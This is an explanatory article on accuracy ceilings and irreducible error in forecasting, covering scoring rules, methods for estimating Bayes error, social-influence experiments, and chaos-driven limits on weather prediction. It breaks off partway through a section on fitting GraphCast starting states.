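# Where irreducible noise limits how far AI can outperform people at prediction

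## What an accuracy ceiling is

An accuracy ceiling is the best average score that any forecaster, human or machine, could reach on a prediction task with a given body of information. The ceiling is at or near perfection for some tasks and low for others, where much of the result depends on chance or on information the forecaster lacks. Statisticians call the error that remains at the ceiling irreducible error, or aleatoric uncertainty. For example, anyone who predicts fair coin tosses will be wrong about half the time, whatever their method.

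Accuracy ceilings matter for AI because AI has surpassed people in fields that look harder than forecasting. A chess program first beat the human world champion in 1997, and programs can now give top players a head start worth about 2.4 pawns, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's AI model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unsolved since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. These results raise the question of whether AI must also beat people at predicting elections or next month's weather.

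Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* that a perfect system would answer every mathematics problem correctly and with full confidence. Weather and market moves, however, contain randomness that no forecaster can predict. How far AI can outperform people therefore depends on the headroom, the distance between the best human score and the ceiling, which is the score of the best possible rule. If the best people call 70% of some set of elections correctly and the best possible rule would call 72%, even a system of unlimited intelligence can gain only two points.

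Astral Codex Ten describes two possibilities for forecasting world events. Either people are already close to the limit and AI will level off at or slightly above their accuracy, or AI will keep improving until it is far more accurate than they are. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting. Both camps can agree that the ceiling is below 100% and somewhat above today's best, since even the best human forecaster has bad days, but they disagree about where in that range it lies.

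### How researchers score forecasts

Most of the evidence on ceilings comes in one of a few measures.

- The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.
- Bayes error is the irreducible error of a classification task, counted as the share of cases that the best possible rule gets wrong. If 20% of patients with identical records relapse, the best rule predicts "no relapse" for all of them and misses 20%.
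- R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for. A model with an R-squared of 0.2 for school grades leaves four fifths of the differences between pupils unexplained.
- AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a model with an AUC of 0.8 assigns the higher risk to the one who died four times in five.
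- Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather service is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which it forecast a 30% chance.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) note in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that a constant forecast of the overall frequency is calibrated. If it rains in a city on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every day is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

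### Splitting the score into avoidable error and a floor

The Brier score has a property that makes the ceiling easy to see. Call everything the forecaster may know at the time of the forecast the information set. Let q be the true probability of the event given that information, p the probability the forecaster states, and y the outcome, 1 or 0. The forecaster's miss, p − y, is the sum of two gaps. One is p − q, the forecaster's own mistake. The other is q − y, the distance between the correct probability and what then happened. Squaring the sum gives

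(p − y)² = (p − q)² + 2(p − q)(q − y) + (q − y)²

Now average over events. Given the information set, y averages q, so q − y averages zero, and the forecaster knows nothing further that could make p − q rise and fall with it. The middle term drops out. In the last term, the event happens with probability q and leaves a squared gap of (1 − q)², or fails to happen with probability 1 − q and leaves q². Weighted together these come to q(1 − q). Writing E for the average over all events:

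E[(p − y)²] = E[(p − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)]

The first term on the right is avoidable error. The second is the floor, the score of a forecaster who always states the correct probability. Splits of this kind go back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy in 1972, and *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough* (2024) calls the two terms in this split epistemic loss and irreducible loss.

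Take a set of events that each have a 60% chance. A perfect forecaster states 0.6 every time and scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Someone who knows nothing and states 0.5 every time scores 0.25. All the skill in the world is worth 0.01 on such questions. Now take events whose chance is always either 5% or 95%, in equal numbers. Blind guessing still scores 0.25, but the floor drops to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so skill is worth about twenty times as much. The other measures move in the same direction:

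| Best achievable result | Every event at 60% | Half at 5%, half at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Share of wrong calls (Bayes error) | 40% | 5% |
| R-squared | 0 | 0.81 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Even a flawless forecaster would get the zero and the 0.5 in the middle column, because when every event has the same chance, there are no differences to explain and no cases to rank.

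A raw score therefore can't be used to judge a forecaster's skill unless the floor is known. If one forecaster scores 0.24 on the first set and another scores 0.10 on the second, the first is perfect, while the second, despite the much better score, has 0.0525 of avoidable error, equivalent to missing the true probability by 23 percentage points every time. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) reports the same reversal in simulations of medical risk. Perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.168 on one distribution of patient risks, while forecasts that ran 10 points too high scored 0.064 on a more lopsided one. Percentages of correct calls have the same problem, since 85% means little without knowing how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise,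 where a perfect record is unimpressive.

A common remedy is to compare the forecaster with the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) does this for large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, because a low Brier score alone does not establish how much information a model extracts. The comparison helps measure how much a model improves on the base rate, but not how much further it could improve. For the 60% events, the base rate is already the best possible forecast, so a model that matches it cannot improve.

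Small errors also change the score very little. A forecast that is off by 10 percentage points scores 0.01 worse on average, whatever the value of q. Luck can easily produce a difference that large. When Hoessly simulated perfect forecasts of 1,000 events with chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the middle 95% of scores ran from 0.154 to 0.179. Scoring two forecasters on the same questions cancels much of this luck, but near a ceiling it can still take a great many questions to tell an excellent forecaster from a decent one.

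Nobody observes q. Each election happens once and each patient either relapses or does not, so researchers have to estimate the floor indirectly.

### Why the ceiling depends on information

The floor depends on q, which is a probability given an information set, so a new measurement can change the floor.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives a small example. Cases come in two equally common types, and the event happens in 90% of one type and 10% of the other. A forecaster who cannot tell the types apart can do no better than predict 50% every time, so the floor on expected squared error is 0.25. If a test reveals the type, the floor falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The whole gain of 0.16 comes from the test. The forecaster was already calibrated and making no mistakes before it, and a more skilled forecaster with the same data would also have scored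 0.25.

A parallel result holds for the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, states that the largest possible improvement over the base rate equals the mutual information between the information set and the outcome, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Summarizing or transforming the data can reduce this quantity but never increase it. Catt distinguishes forecasts limited by the model from those limited by the information. In one of Catt's examples, each value in a series keeps 30% of the previous value's departure from the average, plus fresh noise. Even the best possible model has an R-squared of only 9% one step ahead and under 1% two steps ahead.

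Intelligence can still help when the ceiling is low, though it cannot recover information that the data do not contain. Error from not understanding how the world works is avoidable, because q is the probability that a forecaster with perfect understanding would derive from the available data. People may be far from deriving it. An intelligent forecaster may also work out which measurement is worth making and make it, which changes the information set.

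*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, distinguishes two ways of adding data. Collecting more past cases helps a model learn the right probabilities, while recording more features of each case lowers the error floor on average. A hospital with a million patient records that each contain little information may estimate q very precisely and still predict outcomes poorly.

Extra cases improve a forecast only if they come from the right source. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem in which a single hidden flip of a fair coin decides every outcome at one site, while all the training data come from a second site where outcomes are unrelated coin flips. A billion more records from the second site would leave the forecaster at 50% accuracy on the first, but one observation from the first site would reveal every outcome there. Young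 concludes that nobody can call uncertainty reducible or irreducible without stating what data the forecaster may collect.

Researchers disagree about what "irreducible" means. According to *Position* (2025), some use it for any error that the best model of a chosen type cannot remove, and others only for error that no model could remove because the data lack the necessary features. Only the second definition suits the question of how far AI can go, because a limit on one type of model disappears when someone builds another type.

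### Noise in the world and noise in judgment

People who judge the same case often disagree. This inconsistency is easy to confuse with irreducible error, but it is a fault in the forecasters and can be removed. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, give the example of two doctors in one city who give different diagnoses to identical patients. In an interview with Contagious, *Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony on the blind spots of judgement*, Kahneman recalls asking executives at an insurance company how much two of their underwriters would differ in pricing the same case. They expected about 10%, but the actual average difference was about 50%. Kahneman uses a separate term, "objective ignorance", for the unpredictability of the world itself.

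*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a coin game to show how the two affect the score differently. Someone flips a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads.

A forecaster with no further information gives a probability of 0.25 and expects a Brier score of 0.1875, the lowest expected score possible with that information. A forecaster who learns the first toss gives 0 after tails and 0.5 after heads, and expects a score of 0.125. A third forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one, so also gives 0 or 0.5, but expects a score of 0.25, which is worse than the forecaster with no further information. The second and third forecasters' probabilities vary by the same amount, but only the second's variation is related to the outcome, while the third's is judgment noise.

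Satopää and colleagues then applied a statistical model of this distinction to a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. For forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved, they estimated that removing judgment noise would cut the comparison groups' Brier scores by roughly 50%. Superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in such tournaments, had far less judgment noise than untrained individuals. The researchers concede that their noise estimate may include systematic errors that the model doesn't represent, so the 50% figure is rough. Even so, a good part of the error that seemed to come from an unpredictable world was probably due to inconsistent forecasting.

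Averaging forecasts is an easy way to remove some of the error. In Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues' *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging does not remove an error that all the forecasters share.

Kahneman also says in the interview that rules and algorithms are free of noise, since the same input always gives the same answer. That is true of a fixed formula but less true of language models, which usually sample their answers and can give a different probability on each run. AI forecasters therefore have removable noise too. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained a model under several scoring rules and found that some versions became less noisy, while others became noisier and lost part of what they had gained from lower bias and better information.

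Mistaking reducible noise for irreducible noise can make an accuracy ceiling seem lower than it is. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs, shrunk from larger ones, for testing image classifiers. Researchers had about 50 people label each shrunken image and used their disagreement to measure how ambiguous it was. From this they calculated the lowest possible error rate, but an existing AI model had already achieved a lower one. Ushio and colleagues attribute the problem to the labelling, because the original labels dated from before the pictures were shrunk, while the 50 people saw only the shrunken versions. The researchers had therefore treated human difficulty with blurry images as a limit on every possible classifier.

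### Where irreducible error comes from

The main source of irreducible noise in weather is chaos. Small errors in the measured starting state grow until they overwhelm the forecast, so better instruments can extend useful forecasts only up to a limit. In financial markets, the main source is competition, because traders who spot a predictable gain act on it, and their trades remove it.

Close contests limit how accurate election forecasts can be. When two sides are nearly level, q is near 0.5 and the floor is near its maximum of 0.25. Sports leagues deliberately create close contests through salary caps and draft systems, which, as Astral Codex Ten points out, exist to keep the result in doubt.

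Much of what happens to patients, and in people's lives more broadly, depends on factors nobody measured and on events that happen after the forecast. A new test or a longer questionnaire might capture some of the unmeasured factors, but no record made on the day of a prognosis can include an infection the patient catches six months later.

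## How researchers estimate the ceiling

A forecaster who reaches a given accuracy over enough forecasts has shown that the ceiling is at least that high. Showing that it is no higher requires different evidence, because the claim must also hold for methods nobody has tried yet. Most researchers who attempt this take cases that look the same to a forecaster and measure how much their outcomes differ.

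### Rerunning history

The most direct approach is to run the same process several times from the same starting point and compare the results. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a website called Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could play a song, rate it and download it for free.

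The site assigned visitors at random. A fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest went into eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people per world each time. The songs appeared in random order in the first run and in order of downloads within each world in the second, which made earlier visitors' choices harder to ignore.

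To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads across every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. A song with 6% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another would add a difference of four percentage points. Some difference would appear even if nobody influenced anybody, because 700 people are a small sample, so the researchers also split the roughly 1,400 people who had chosen independently into random halves and compared those. In both runs, the worlds differed from each other more than the halves did, and the worlds differed more in the second run than in the first.

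Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent visitors. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but that almost any other result was possible.

Running the same songs in many worlds comes close to measuring irreducible error directly. Before launch, the best possible forecast of a song's share is its average across those worlds, and the scatter around that average is the error that remains. This sets an upper bound on the accuracy of any forecast based only on the songs and the general makeup of the audience. A forecast made after the first few hundred downloads has a higher ceiling, because early counts carry information that the songs do not. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, researchers inverted the songs' apparent popularity, and for most songs the false popularity became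 real over time.

Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and reviews add to it, so their numbers do not apply to the record industry. The larger problem is that few processes can be rerun. An election, for example, cannot be repeated under the same conditions. Weather researchers come closest to a rerun with twin experiments, which run a simulated atmosphere from almost identical starting states.

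### Simulating a world with perfect knowledge

When a process happens only once, researchers can build a model of it and run the model many times. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, did this for Twitter cascades, the chains of reposts that follow a posted link. They also tried to predict real cascades, so their accuracy can be compared with the limit found in the model.

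"Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems" used 852 million tweets from February 2015 to predict the size of real Twitter cascades. Its models used only information available before each link was posted, such as the link's topic, the user's following and how the user's earlier posts had done. The best model had an R-squared of 0.42, or 0.48 on the 183 million tweets with every feature, compared with about 0.34 in earlier research. The link's content alone gave an R-squared below 0.05, while the user's past success alone predicted cascade size almost as well as all the features together.

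The simulation used a network of 7 million accounts on which links spread like an infection. Each link had an infectiousness, the average number of further people to whom each sharer passes it on. The researchers took 10,000 starting users and 800 levels of infectiousness, and ran 1,000 cascades for each combination, 8 billion in all. Since each batch of 1,000 began identically, the differences within a batch are pure luck. The best possible R-squared is then

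1 − (average variance among identical starts) / (variance among all cascades)

If identical starts had a variance of 40 and all cascades together had a variance of 100, the ceiling would be 0.60.

When every link was equally infectious, at a level that fits Twitter, the ceiling was 0.93. When infectiousness varied by 15% from link to link, the ceiling fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew each link's exact value. Martin and colleagues suggest the drop occurs because variation adds some highly infectious links, whose cascades are larger and more erratic. Imperfect knowledge lowers the ceiling further. In one setting, R-squared fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error in the forecaster's estimate of infectiousness grew from 20% to 30%.

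The real ceiling is at least 0.48, because a model reached that. The simulated ceilings apply to Twitter only to the extent that the simulation resembles it, and Martin and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leaves out clusters of friends and people's limited attention, among other things. They conclude that realistic limits are not far from what they achieved in practice. That seems too strong, because the limit depends on how much the appeal of real links varies, which they could not observe. There would be much more room for improvement above 0.48 if the ceiling were 0.93 than if it were 0.60.

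### Grouping identical cases

Sometimes a dataset already contains many outcomes for exactly the same case. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use such data to work out how much of the achievable accuracy a theory delivers. They build a lookup table with one row for each distinct case and predict the average of the past outcomes in that row. With enough outcomes per row, no rule that uses the same information can do noticeably better. They then place the theory between a naive guess and the table:

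completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − table's error)

In one example, 179 students in Zurich stated the smallest guaranteed payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. The error is the average squared gap between the predicted and stated payments.

| Prediction rule | Error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Naive guess: the lottery's average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
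| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Expected utility theory allows for people's dislike of risk, and cumulative prospect theory also allows for how they misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. Prospect theory removes 36.43 of the 38.23 points of error that any theory could remove, or 95%. Its remaining error is 67.38, but even a perfect theory would have an error of 65.58 because the students disagreed so much about the same lotteries.

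A model can be about equally complete on two tasks even when its error rates differ. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a model of how people play unfamiliar games, and it mispredicted 49% of moves in one set of games and 44% in another. The lowest achievable error was also lower in the second set, at 34% against 41%, and the model's completeness was about the same in both, at 67% and 68%. When people tried to make up random sequences of coin flips, the best model of their mistakes was only 24% complete, so researchers still have patterns to find in those sequences.

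The table's score is a lower bound on the ceiling because its averages come from limited data. For the lotteries, the bound is close to the ceiling because each row's average uses about 160 responses, and a sample of that size raises the expected error by only roughly one part in 160, or 0.4 points.

The 100% applies only to forecasts that use a lottery's prizes and probabilities. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that grouping the students by their answers to other lotteries would add information and could lower the floor. They also couldn't tell whether prospect theory scores so well because it is right or because its four adjustable parameters let it match the table. A newer version of the measure, in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), scores the full range of predictions a theory allows, while the original scores only the best-fitting one.

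The main drawback of a lookup table is that it needs many outcomes per case. A hospital record with hundreds of measurements is practically unique, so the table would have one patient per row and nothing to average.

### Comparing each case with its nearest neighbour

When no two cases are identical, similar ones may do. The nearest-neighbour rule predicts that a new case will turn out as the most similar past case did. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that with unlimited data this simple rule puts limits on the Bayes error from both sides. If R is the Bayes error and N is the error of the nearest-neighbour rule, then

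R ≤ N ≤ 2R(1 − R)

The left half holds because no rule has a lower error rate than the best one. For the right half, with unlimited data the nearest neighbour is practically identical to the new case, so the event has the same probability q in both. Copying the neighbour's outcome fails when the event happens in one case and not in the other, which has probability 2q(1 − q). The best rule fails with probability r, the smaller of q and 1 − q, so the copying error for a single case is 2r(1 − r). Because the curve 2r(1 − r) bends downward, the average copying error over cases with different values of r is at most the value of the curve at the average r.

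Suppose the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong 18% of the time. The Bayes error, R, is then at most 18%, and solving 2R(1 − R) = 0.18 gives a lower bound of 10%. The best possible accuracy is therefore between 82% and 90%.

Cover and Hart's error gives a single value for the Brier floor, rather than a range. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) explains that this error is the rate at which two independent outcomes of the same case disagree. Half of that rate is the average of q(1 − q), which is the Brier floor, 0.09 in the example.

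This calculation assumes unlimited data. With real records, the nearest past case may not be very near, especially when each record has many features, and the rule then makes extra mistakes that irreducible noise doesn't cause. If a shortage of records raised the rule's error from 18% to 32%, the same calculation would put the Bayes error at 20% or more when it might be 10%, so the ceiling would look lower than it is. The upper limit on the Bayes error still holds, because a rule has achieved that error rate.

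### Using disagreement between annotators

Another group of methods uses a probability for each case, called a soft label, and doesn't need similar cases. The probability is often the share of annotators (people who label data) who chose each answer. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimate the Bayes error for questions with two possible answers by averaging the smaller share from each case. This requires neither a model nor the items that were labeled. If 100%, 90% and 60% of annotators say that three pictures show an animal, the smaller shares are 0%, 10% and 40%, and the estimated Bayes error is about 17%.

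This method gave an estimated error floor of 3.48% on a binary version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. An ordinary image classifier had an error of 3.85%, so it had little room to improve. Ishida and colleagues also estimated the floor for predicting which papers a machine-learning conference, ICLR, would accept. They converted reviewers' average scores into probabilities of acceptance and got between 6.8% and 9.6%, depending on the year. These estimates apply to predictions made from the average score alone, so someone who also read the reviews might do better.

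These estimates can be too high or too low. The estimated error floor for the shrunken CIFAR-10 photographs was too high, and an AI model's error fell below it. When Ishida and colleagues scored that model against labels drawn from the same annotators used for the estimate, its error rose to about the floor or slightly above it.

Using too few annotators biases the floor downward, which makes the ceiling look too high. If people in general split evenly on a picture, it should contribute 50% to the floor. But three annotators will all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the smaller share averages only 25%. Ushio and colleagues proved that the bias is always in this direction but shrinks quickly as annotators are added when most cases are clear-cut. They showed that with about 50 annotators per picture, the bias was below 0.3 percentage points for a two-class version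 of CIFAR-10, where the earlier guarantee allowed up to 56.

They also proposed a correction for annotators who are too confident or too cautious but still rank the cases correctly. It fits a rising curve that links the annotators' shares to the actual labels, then reads the corrected probabilities off it. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) extended the method to the best achievable AUC. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) covers tasks in which one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

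It is hard to tell whether an estimator works, because nobody knows the true ceiling of a real dataset. One test replaces a known share of the outcomes with coin flips and checks whether the estimated error rises as it should. If the Bayes error was between 0 and 5% and coin flips replace 20% of the outcomes, the new Bayes error must be between 10% and 14%. An estimator that returns 3% both before and after the replacement fails the test. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama also adapted this test to AUC.

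Even careful estimates of the ceiling can differ widely when there are few annotators. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) examined texts that people had labelled by emotion, with an average of 3.4 annotators per text. A publicly available classifier that sorted the texts into seven categories was wrong on 38.8% of them. Two standard formulas gave irreducible error rates of 26% and 39%. Depending on the corrections used for careless annotators and small samples, the irreducible share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the ceiling. Inoshita concluded only that at least about a third of the error is irreducible.

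Inoshita also notes that agreement between annotators is not a ceiling for models. Suppose that on every text 80% of people choose one label and 20% another. Two people will agree 68% of the time, but a model that always gives the majority label will match a random person 80% of the time.

Soft labels work best for predicting human judgments rather than future events. Fifty people may split evenly on whether a government will fall because they lack information, not because the true probability is 50%. They can also all agree and be wrong. Researchers could correct the crowd's probabilities using the outcomes of many past cases, but that would give the ceiling for someone who knows only what the crowd thinks. A better-informed forecaster could have a higher ceiling.

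### Why a plateau is weak evidence

Each score a method achieves is a lower bound on the ceiling, so many different methods can stop at about the same score without having reached it. Fudenberg and colleagues make this point about comparing theories with machine-learning algorithms, since an algorithm may fall short of the best achievable score by an unknown amount.

The methods may all lack the same information. If fifty teams train models on one survey, they may all reach the ceiling for that survey, but adding a question to the survey could raise that ceiling. This could be true of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which research teams used a shared set of survey data to predict how children's lives would turn out.

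Different methods may also level off at the same accuracy because they all have too few examples. For instance, the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions might completely determine an outcome, but by an arbitrary rule without any pattern. There are 1,048,576 possible sets of answers. With 10,000 past records, a new case would match an old one less than 1% of the time, and every method could only guess on the rest. Linear models, neural networks and human experts would all level off at about 50% accuracy, even though the ceiling is 100%. Real outcomes have more pattern than this, but a milder form of the same shortfall can occur. Finance researchers use the term "limits-to-learning gap" for the difference between the predictability that exists and the part that anyone can learn from limited data.

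In the Twitter study, one feature predicted almost as well as all of them together. Partly from this plateau, Martin and colleagues inferred that much of the unexplained variation is luck, though they allowed that new features or other models might do better. The earlier research that reached only 0.34 had also found that further features improved predictions little beyond what a user's past success provided. Martin and colleagues then reached 0.48 with more data and richer features, though on a different set of tweets.

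Four of Inoshita's classifiers, all trained on the same kind of labels, had error rates between 38% and 42%, and a larger network did no better than the small ones. The best classifier had reached the lowest possible error by one estimate, but another estimate implied that about 60% of the classifiers' error was still avoidable.

A plateau is more convincing when a separate measurement of the noise puts the limit at about the same level. For the lotteries, prospect theory came within two points of the floor implied by the students' disagreement, and when Fudenberg and colleagues tried another machine-learning method on the same data, it did slightly worse than the lookup table.

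## How chaos limits weather forecasts

Weather services measure the current state of the atmosphere and use a computer model to calculate how it will change. The physical laws the model uses involve no chance, so a perfect model with perfect measurements would have no irreducible error. But real measurements have gaps and errors, and chaos makes those errors grow, so the accuracy ceiling falls as lead time increases. The ceiling is high for tomorrow's weather, but for a particular day three months from now, even the best possible forecast is little better than the average for the time of year.

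### How a small error grows

While an error is small, it grows by roughly the same percentage every day. If the starting error is e₀ and the growth rate is λ, the error after t days is

e(t) = e₀ exp(λt)

A forecast stops being useful once its error reaches some tolerance. Setting e(t) equal to the tolerance and solving for t gives the horizon, T:

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / e₀)

Because of the logarithm, the horizon depends on how many times the error must double to reach the tolerance. In *Climatic Predictability* (1975), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz reported that large computer models of the atmosphere generally gave a doubling time of two to four days. Suppose the doubling time is three days and a forecast is useless once its winds are off by 16 metres per second.

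| Starting wind error | Doublings needed to reach 16 m/s | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 3 | 9 days |
| 1 m/s | 4 | 12 days |
| 0.5 m/s | 5 | 15 days |
| 0.25 m/s | 6 | 18 days |
| 0.001 m/s | about 14 | about 42 days |

Each halving of the starting error adds three days to the forecast horizon, no matter how small the error already is. To extend the horizon from 9 to 18 days, a weather service would have to cut its starting error to an eighth. To extend it from 18 to 36 days, it would have to cut the remaining error to a sixty-fourth.

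The formula is only approximate for large errors, because their growth slows as they approach the typical difference between two unrelated weather maps. It also implies that good enough instruments could extend the horizon indefinitely, though Lorenz had already argued in 1969 that they could not.

### Why the horizon stays finite

The formula applies one growth rate to every error, but errors in small weather features grow much faster than errors in large ones. An error in forecasting a single cloud reaches its maximum size within hours, while an error in forecasting a storm system takes days. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), Lorenz used a simple mathematical model to study how errors pass from small features to larger ones.

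A sum with made-up numbers shows why this leads to a finite horizon. Suppose errors need five days to spread from storm systems to the largest weather patterns, and each step further down in size takes half as long as the step above it. A forecaster who knows everything down to the size of storm systems has five days before the largest patterns become unpredictable. Measuring the next smaller size as well adds 2.5 days, the size below that adds 1.25 days, and so on:

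5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625 + … = 10 days

However fine the measurements, the total forecast range never exceeds ten days. Lorenz's own model gave a limit of about an hour for features the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for storm systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. Lorenz proposed that observers could not tell such a system from a random one, even though its equations contain no randomness. If so, forecasters cannot reduce the remaining error any more than they can reduce the error in predicting a coin toss.

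The result requires small features to carry enough of the atmosphere's energy. If energy drops off too quickly as features get smaller, the forecast horizon can keep growing as measurements improve. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes Lorenz's theory as widely accepted but his 1969 model as less widely accepted. The main objection is that the model uses an equation for two-dimensional flow, while Lorenz emphasized results for an energy distribution typical of other turbulence.

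In 1975 Lorenz made the argument using ordinary forecast errors. Small-scale errors reach their maximum size within a fraction of a day. After about a day, they cause wind errors of about 1 m/s in the larger patterns, even if the forecaster measured those patterns perfectly. These wind errors then double every three days. With the table's 16 m/s tolerance, the forecast horizon is at most one day plus four doublings, or 13 days, so the 15, 18 and 42 days in the lower rows are unattainable.

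### Measuring the limit with twin experiments

Most estimates of the limit come from running computer models from two or more similar starting states (Lorenz, 1982). In a twin experiment, researchers treat one run as the real weather and another as a forecast of it. Both runs use the same model, so any difference between them comes from the starting state. The researchers then shrink the starting difference and check whether the forecast horizon keeps growing or levels off.

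Zhang, Emanuel and colleagues (2019), in *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, ran sets of forecasts with the 9-kilometre model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and twin experiments with a 3-kilometre American model. These were two of the most detailed global models then available. Forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics were useful for about 10 days. Cutting the error in the starting conditions to a tenth would add up to five days, but would help much less with small features such as thunderstorms.

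A tenfold cut is about 3.3 halvings, so each halving extends the forecast by at most a day and a half. Zhang and colleagues say that gaining the extra days would take better models, observations and data assimilation, the process of combining scattered observations into one estimate of the atmosphere's state. An AI system could help with data assimilation without new instruments, because a better method can estimate the starting state more accurately from the same observations.

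Žagar and Szunyogh objected that Zhang and colleagues had not dealt properly with model errors. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) answers that model error does not affect the intrinsic limit, which is how far ahead forecasts could reach even with a nearly perfect model. That is true, but the limit is estimated using models, so if simulated clouds amplify errors faster than real clouds do, the estimate will be too short.

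Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, measured how small errors grow in ICON, a physics-based weather model. They started five runs that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty about the atmosphere's state. On a grid fine enough to simulate storm clouds directly, the variance between runs in the wind about nine kilometres up grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. The differences then spread outward from the storms into larger weather patterns. After about two days, the variance's growth slowed to one doubling a day.

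Meteorologists often call this rapid growth and spread of tiny errors the butterfly effect. The term can also mean ordinary sensitivity to starting conditions, but Selz and Craig reserve it for errors that grow faster the smaller they are, which makes the forecast horizon finite.

To look for the limit, Selz and Craig varied the starting uncertainty from today's level down to a thousandth of it and ran each set of forecasts for 45 days. They used coarser grids because the finest required too much computation. They counted a forecast as useful until the spread reached a quarter of its maximum, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. Each halving of the starting uncertainty extended the useful forecast by the same amount of time, down to about a tenth of today's level. Below that the gains shrank, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In other twin experiments, errors kept growing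 for 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

These results also mean that the butterfly effect isn't yet the main obstacle for weather services. Larger errors in the starting state will matter more until starting uncertainty falls to about a tenth of today's. Durran and Gingrich (2014) likewise suggest that errors in large weather patterns, rather than errors spreading up from the smallest features, may often limit regional forecasts.

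The two-week figure traditionally applies to the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a smooth quantity that meteorologists use to track large weather patterns. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) gives shorter predictability ranges of one to two days for rain from storm clouds and one to three days for the intensity of a tropical cyclone that has reached its mature stage.

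### Starting states fitted with hindsight

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) disputes the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind AI model trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. GraphCast takes two maps of the atmosphere six hours apart, predicts the map six hours later, and repeats the process to forecast further ahead. Researchers can work backwards through the network to calculate how a small change in the starting maps would alter the forecast.

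Vonich and Hakim used this to search for better starting maps:

1. They ran a forecast from the ERA5 maps and compared it with the weather that followed.
2. They calculated which small changes to the starting maps would have reduced the error, and made those changes.
3. They repeated this many times for a two-day forecast, then lengthened the forecast by three days at a time and continued adjusting.

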